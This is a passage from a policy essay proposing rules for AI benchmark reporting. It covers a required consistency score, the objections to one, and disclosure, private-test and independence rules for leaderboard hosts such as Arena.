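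A required statement for GPT-6.2 Astra might read, "At its highest setting, this model made at least one mistake in 16 tries on 8% of simple tasks (range 3% to 12%)." Like the CFD warning, this shows the buyer how often things go wrong.

Several smaller choices would also need rules, including how to score refusals and which model grades the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and counting refusals as mistakes lowered its score from about 67% to 63%. A Google model graded the answers, though an audit with an Anthropic model found that only 3% of those marked wrong might have been right. An OpenAI model also ranked first on Google's test, which is some evidence that Google didn't design the test to favor its own models.

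The researchers' choice of questions is harder to correct for. They kept only questions that at least one model on a panel got wrong. By the end, the panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, the exam may be slightly harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. Wohnig and colleagues criticise another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, for selecting questions in a similar way. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing questions without reference to any model's mistakes, but many questions would then be too easy to separate the models.

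Readers would also need a human score for comparison. People who answered the original questions once, without tools, got 91% right. If they did as well on the variants and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four questions in a group right about 68% of the time. A model that scores 86% over 16 tries may therefore be more consistent than a person working quickly, though most readers would not interpret a 14% failure rate that way.

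### Objections to a required score

AI benchmarks become outdated quickly. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that models now exceed 90% on popular tests, so these tests provide little information about the best models. A model reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of the test's release. A law that takes two years to pass could easily require a test that every model has already mastered.

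A required metric doesn't have to separate the best models, though. If every model on sale reached 99% on the 16-try measure, buyers could stop worrying about simple mistakes, and the rule would have served its purpose. To keep the test useful for longer, a regulator could replace a quarter of the questions each year. It would then have to check whether the new questions were harder, which it could do by giving both sets to people who had seen neither. Models' scores would be unreliable for this, because a model may do better on the old questions after training on them.

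A single overall score also hides differences between uses. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Hydrogen overall on the 16-try measure, by 73.7% to 68.9%. Hydrogen leads by 93% to 83% on mathematics and rule-following but trails by 48% to 62% on questions about images. The overall ranking depends on image questions making up over a third of the exam. As with Medicare's stars, a buyer whose priorities differ from the exam's weights can get the wrong recommendation.

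Separate scores for each kind of task would help, but each would be based on fewer questions. The reasoning and language part has only 18 groups, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true score there, measured at 89%, could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 100%. The regulator would have to pay for more questions or publish fewer categories.

Developers will also train their models to do well on whatever the law measures. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found over 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and training data. Some training for the test would help customers whatever the developer's motive, such as teaching models to count objects correctly every time. But a model may learn the test's questions and still fail on similar ones.

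Humanity's First Exam has two defences against memorisation. Google released only 112 of the 544 questions, and the question variants make it harder to succeed by memorising one version. In one group of four variants about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they rarely failed the other three. But a tester usually has to send the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could save them. Running the model in a sealed environment would prevent that, but developers would have to hand over the model, their most valuable asset. An easier option is to use each question for only one round and legally ban developers from keeping it.

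The most serious objection is that regulators may choose a poor measure and keep it for years. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In New York, an office can add requirements by regulation, which would at least make a bad metric easier to replace than one written into law. An expiry date would force the office to defend the metric every two or three years.

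A regulator could also let developers choose their own tests and set rules only for those that advertise their scores, as the SEC does for fund returns. They would have to state the number of tries, the setup, the exact version, the error range and how many other versions or runs they had tested. This rule would outlast any particular benchmark. However, developers could advertise only the benchmarks that suit them, and buyers couldn't compare two companies that chose different ones. A required test is worth its extra risk mainly where buyers need the same fact about every model, as they probably do for consistency on simple tasks.

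### Rules for the hosts

Regulators could instead set rules for the organisations that rank models. These rules would let the organisations choose their own benchmarks and would directly address their financial incentives.

A disclosure rule could require hosts to name the rated parties that pay them. The threshold might be 1% of the host's revenue, which for Arena in June 2026 would be about $1 million a year. Researchers could then check whether customers' scores rose after they started paying. A yearly list would reveal little about when developers plan to release models, which they might object to disclosing. New York and Illinois already require privately held developers to list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, and the same rule for hosts would settle the conflicting reports about who owns Arena.

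Readers couldn't work out how much to adjust a score from a list of customers, so disclosing customers would work better alongside a rule on private tests. Once a developer released one of the variants it had tested, the host could publish the scores of all of them, or at least their number and the range of their scores. Readers could then see how much luck might have contributed to a "best of 27" score. Developers could respond by testing variants on their own panels instead. They would still find the variant that people like best, but the luck in their private results wouldn't carry over to the public leaderboard, which would rank the model on new votes.

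A host could get the same benefit by calculating the public score only from votes cast after release. This would remove the inflation that Arena only flags with its "preliminary" label, but the score would be less precise for the first few weeks. This would be the least burdensome of the host rules, since no one would have to reveal anything.

Separating sales from scoring has a mixed record. The SEC has barred credit analysts from negotiating fees since 2009, yet the slow downgrades that Herpfer and Maturana found continued until at least 2016. Analysts can know which clients are important to their agency without discussing fees. At Arena, the separation would have to cover the staff who decide how often each model appears and which tests a developer may withdraw. Requiring separate companies for sales and scoring would be more effective, but the company with the leaderboard would need another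 source of income, which Yupp's closure suggests is hard to find.

Random assignment suits paid evaluations and audits better than public votes. A regulator could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign one to each developer and pay it from a common fund. New York already has a way to raise the money, because its law charges large developers a share of the cost of running the new office. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests. A full run of Humanity's First Exam takes 3,264 answers per model, so it is far easier to repeat than a pollution test at a factory chimney. But with only a few qualified evaluators, each would soon be assigned the same developers again, and some might hope to sell those developers other services.

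Strict disclosure rules could burden small non-profits such as ARC Prize, which have the least incentive to favor any company. Exempting hosts that take no money from the companies they rate would solve this and reward independence. Rules for hosts would not cover the tests that developers run themselves and quote in advertisements, so those would need a rule on how developers report their scores.
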